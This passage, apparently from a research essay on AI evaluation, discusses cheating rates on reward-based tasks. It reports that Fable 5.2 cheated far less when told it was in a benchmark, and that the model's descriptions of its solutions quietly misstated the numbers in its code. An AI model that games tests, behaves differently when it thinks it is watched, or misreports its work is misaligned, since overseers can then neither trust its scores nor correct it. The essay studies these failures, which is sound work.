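OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places. The wide range of cheating rates suggests that training with rewards does not inevitably produce frequent cheating, and that developers can do a great deal about it. But a low rate has at least two possible explanations: the model may no longer be disposed to cheat, or it may have learned that tests like these penalise cheating. Højmark and colleagues expect a competent reward-seeker to do well on safety tests for the second reason.

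An experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 gives some support to the second explanation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and in some runs the prompt began with this sentence: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the sentence and 7 per cent with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

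If a model behaves like this, its test score depends on how often it recognises a test. Suppose it cheats 7 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 34 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises half of the tests, it will cheat in 20.5 per cent of them. If a newer version recognises nine in ten, the figure falls to 9.7 per cent, even though the model still cheats 34 per cent of the time when it doesn't recognise a test.

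However, the extra sentence also tells the model that its conduct matters in this task, as well as that someone is watching. A model that simply wanted to do what its developers intended might cheat less for that reason. Højmark and colleagues had the same problem when their documents described only one party's wishes. A better test would state that the benchmark rewards something the developers do not want. Even that might not work if the test is too obvious, since Højmark and colleagues found that some models treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a trap and chose the user.

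Cheating can also become harder to detect. On a wider set of tasks, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. Some of the cases at first looked like mistakes by the automatic judge, but closer reading showed that the numbers in Fable's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, by enough to matter. A judge that relied on the model's own account would have missed this, much as developers would miss shortcuts that a misapplied penalty had taught a model not to mention.

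The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The 34 and 7 per cent figures come from a single task and a single added sentence, which peralice picked as the most telling of the prompt changes in an earlier experiment. When the prompt does not mention testing, part of the improvement remains, with Fable 5.2 cheating in 34 per cent of runs and Fable 5.1 in 57 per cent. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of those runs anyway, but it seems more likely than not that the newest models do cheat less. It is much less clear whether they are also less interested in reward, because nobody has yet published a test of these models that sets what the grader rewards against what the developers want without the models being able to tell.
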